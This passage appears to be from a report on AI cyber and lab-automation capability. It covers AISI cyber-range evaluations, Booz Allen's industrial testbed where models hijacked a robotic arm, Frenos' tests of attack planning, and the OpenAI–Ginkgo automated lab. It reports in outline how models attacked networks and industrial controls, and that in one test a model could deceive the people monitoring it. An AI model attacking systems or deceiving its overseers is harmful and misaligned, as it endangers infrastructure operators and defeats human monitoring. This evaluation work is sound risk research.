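| Zero Energy | Office, hardened | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

The early failures on the industrial range are weak evidence about the models' industrial skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to cross first. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. Each version had only ten attempts at the office range, so chance could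 explain why the later version succeeded six times and the earlier one three. Chance could not easily explain the first successes on the industrial range, which no other model had completed.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder office network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the network the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be the model's fastest run.

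AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the institute considers its findings a lower bound on what the models can do, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test was no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, because many such networks are less secure than the simulated one. The result also matters for industry because attackers often have to cross an office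 network to reach industrial machinery.

Each attempt costs $168, which would deter few people. Restricted access may limit the number of attackers for a time, but Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. He bases this on open-weight models trailing the best models by four to six months. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

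### Tests on real industrial equipment

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, built an isolated testbed resembling a factory, with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight of the firm's attack goals, and in the last test took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

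Booz Allen used two unnamed models from leading developers, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models had to wait for human approval before exploiting a flaw or moving anything. They received no engineering documents, yet they mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster. According to Help Net Security, a single run combined work that would once have taken several specialists days. The need for this kind of preparation limited earlier attackers.

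Some of the defences worked. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often found another route, but they could not have overridden a mechanical relief valve or a switch that works only by hand. Such devices protect a plant even when its screens show false readings, as the screens at Natanz did. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model found that it could both command the controllers and deceive the people monitoring them.

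Attack plans are weaker evidence than working demonstrations. Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on industrial attack planning. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans about nine times in ten, while the best open-weight model did so in 36.2 per cent of attempts. But the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker would not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts the three best models' full success rates at only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent.

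### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Automated laboratories could give AI systems the same direct control over biology and chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for making a standard test protein without living cells, robots tried them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies had cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. People still handled the materials and improved the robots' procedures.

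Judging the results can also require people. In 2023, researchers reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made dozens of new inorganic materials in 17 days. Other chemists who re-examined the data argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the researchers had not shown any of the materials to be new.

Skill, equipment and materials may still be strong barriers. Hong's trial supports this for beginners, most of whom failed even with a laboratory and supplies provided. But robots and remote laboratories, which run experiments that customers order online, may be removing these barriers. The Ginkgo experiment supports this for repetitive work that a company has already set up for its robots. It does not show that an AI system could equip a new laboratory, obtain restricted materials or fix an unfamiliar experiment that was failing. The barriers are lower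 for attacks on industrial plants because the equipment is already there.

Automation replaces the manual skill that the beginners lacked, but someone still has to own, stock and maintain the robots. A government can afford its own automated laboratory, but it can also hire experts, so automation would mainly speed up its work. A small group without experts would gain more, but would probably have to rent time from a company that can check its customers and refuse suspicious work. If suitable robots became cheap enough for such a group to buy, that check would disappear, and the suppliers of materials would have to refuse suspicious orders instead.
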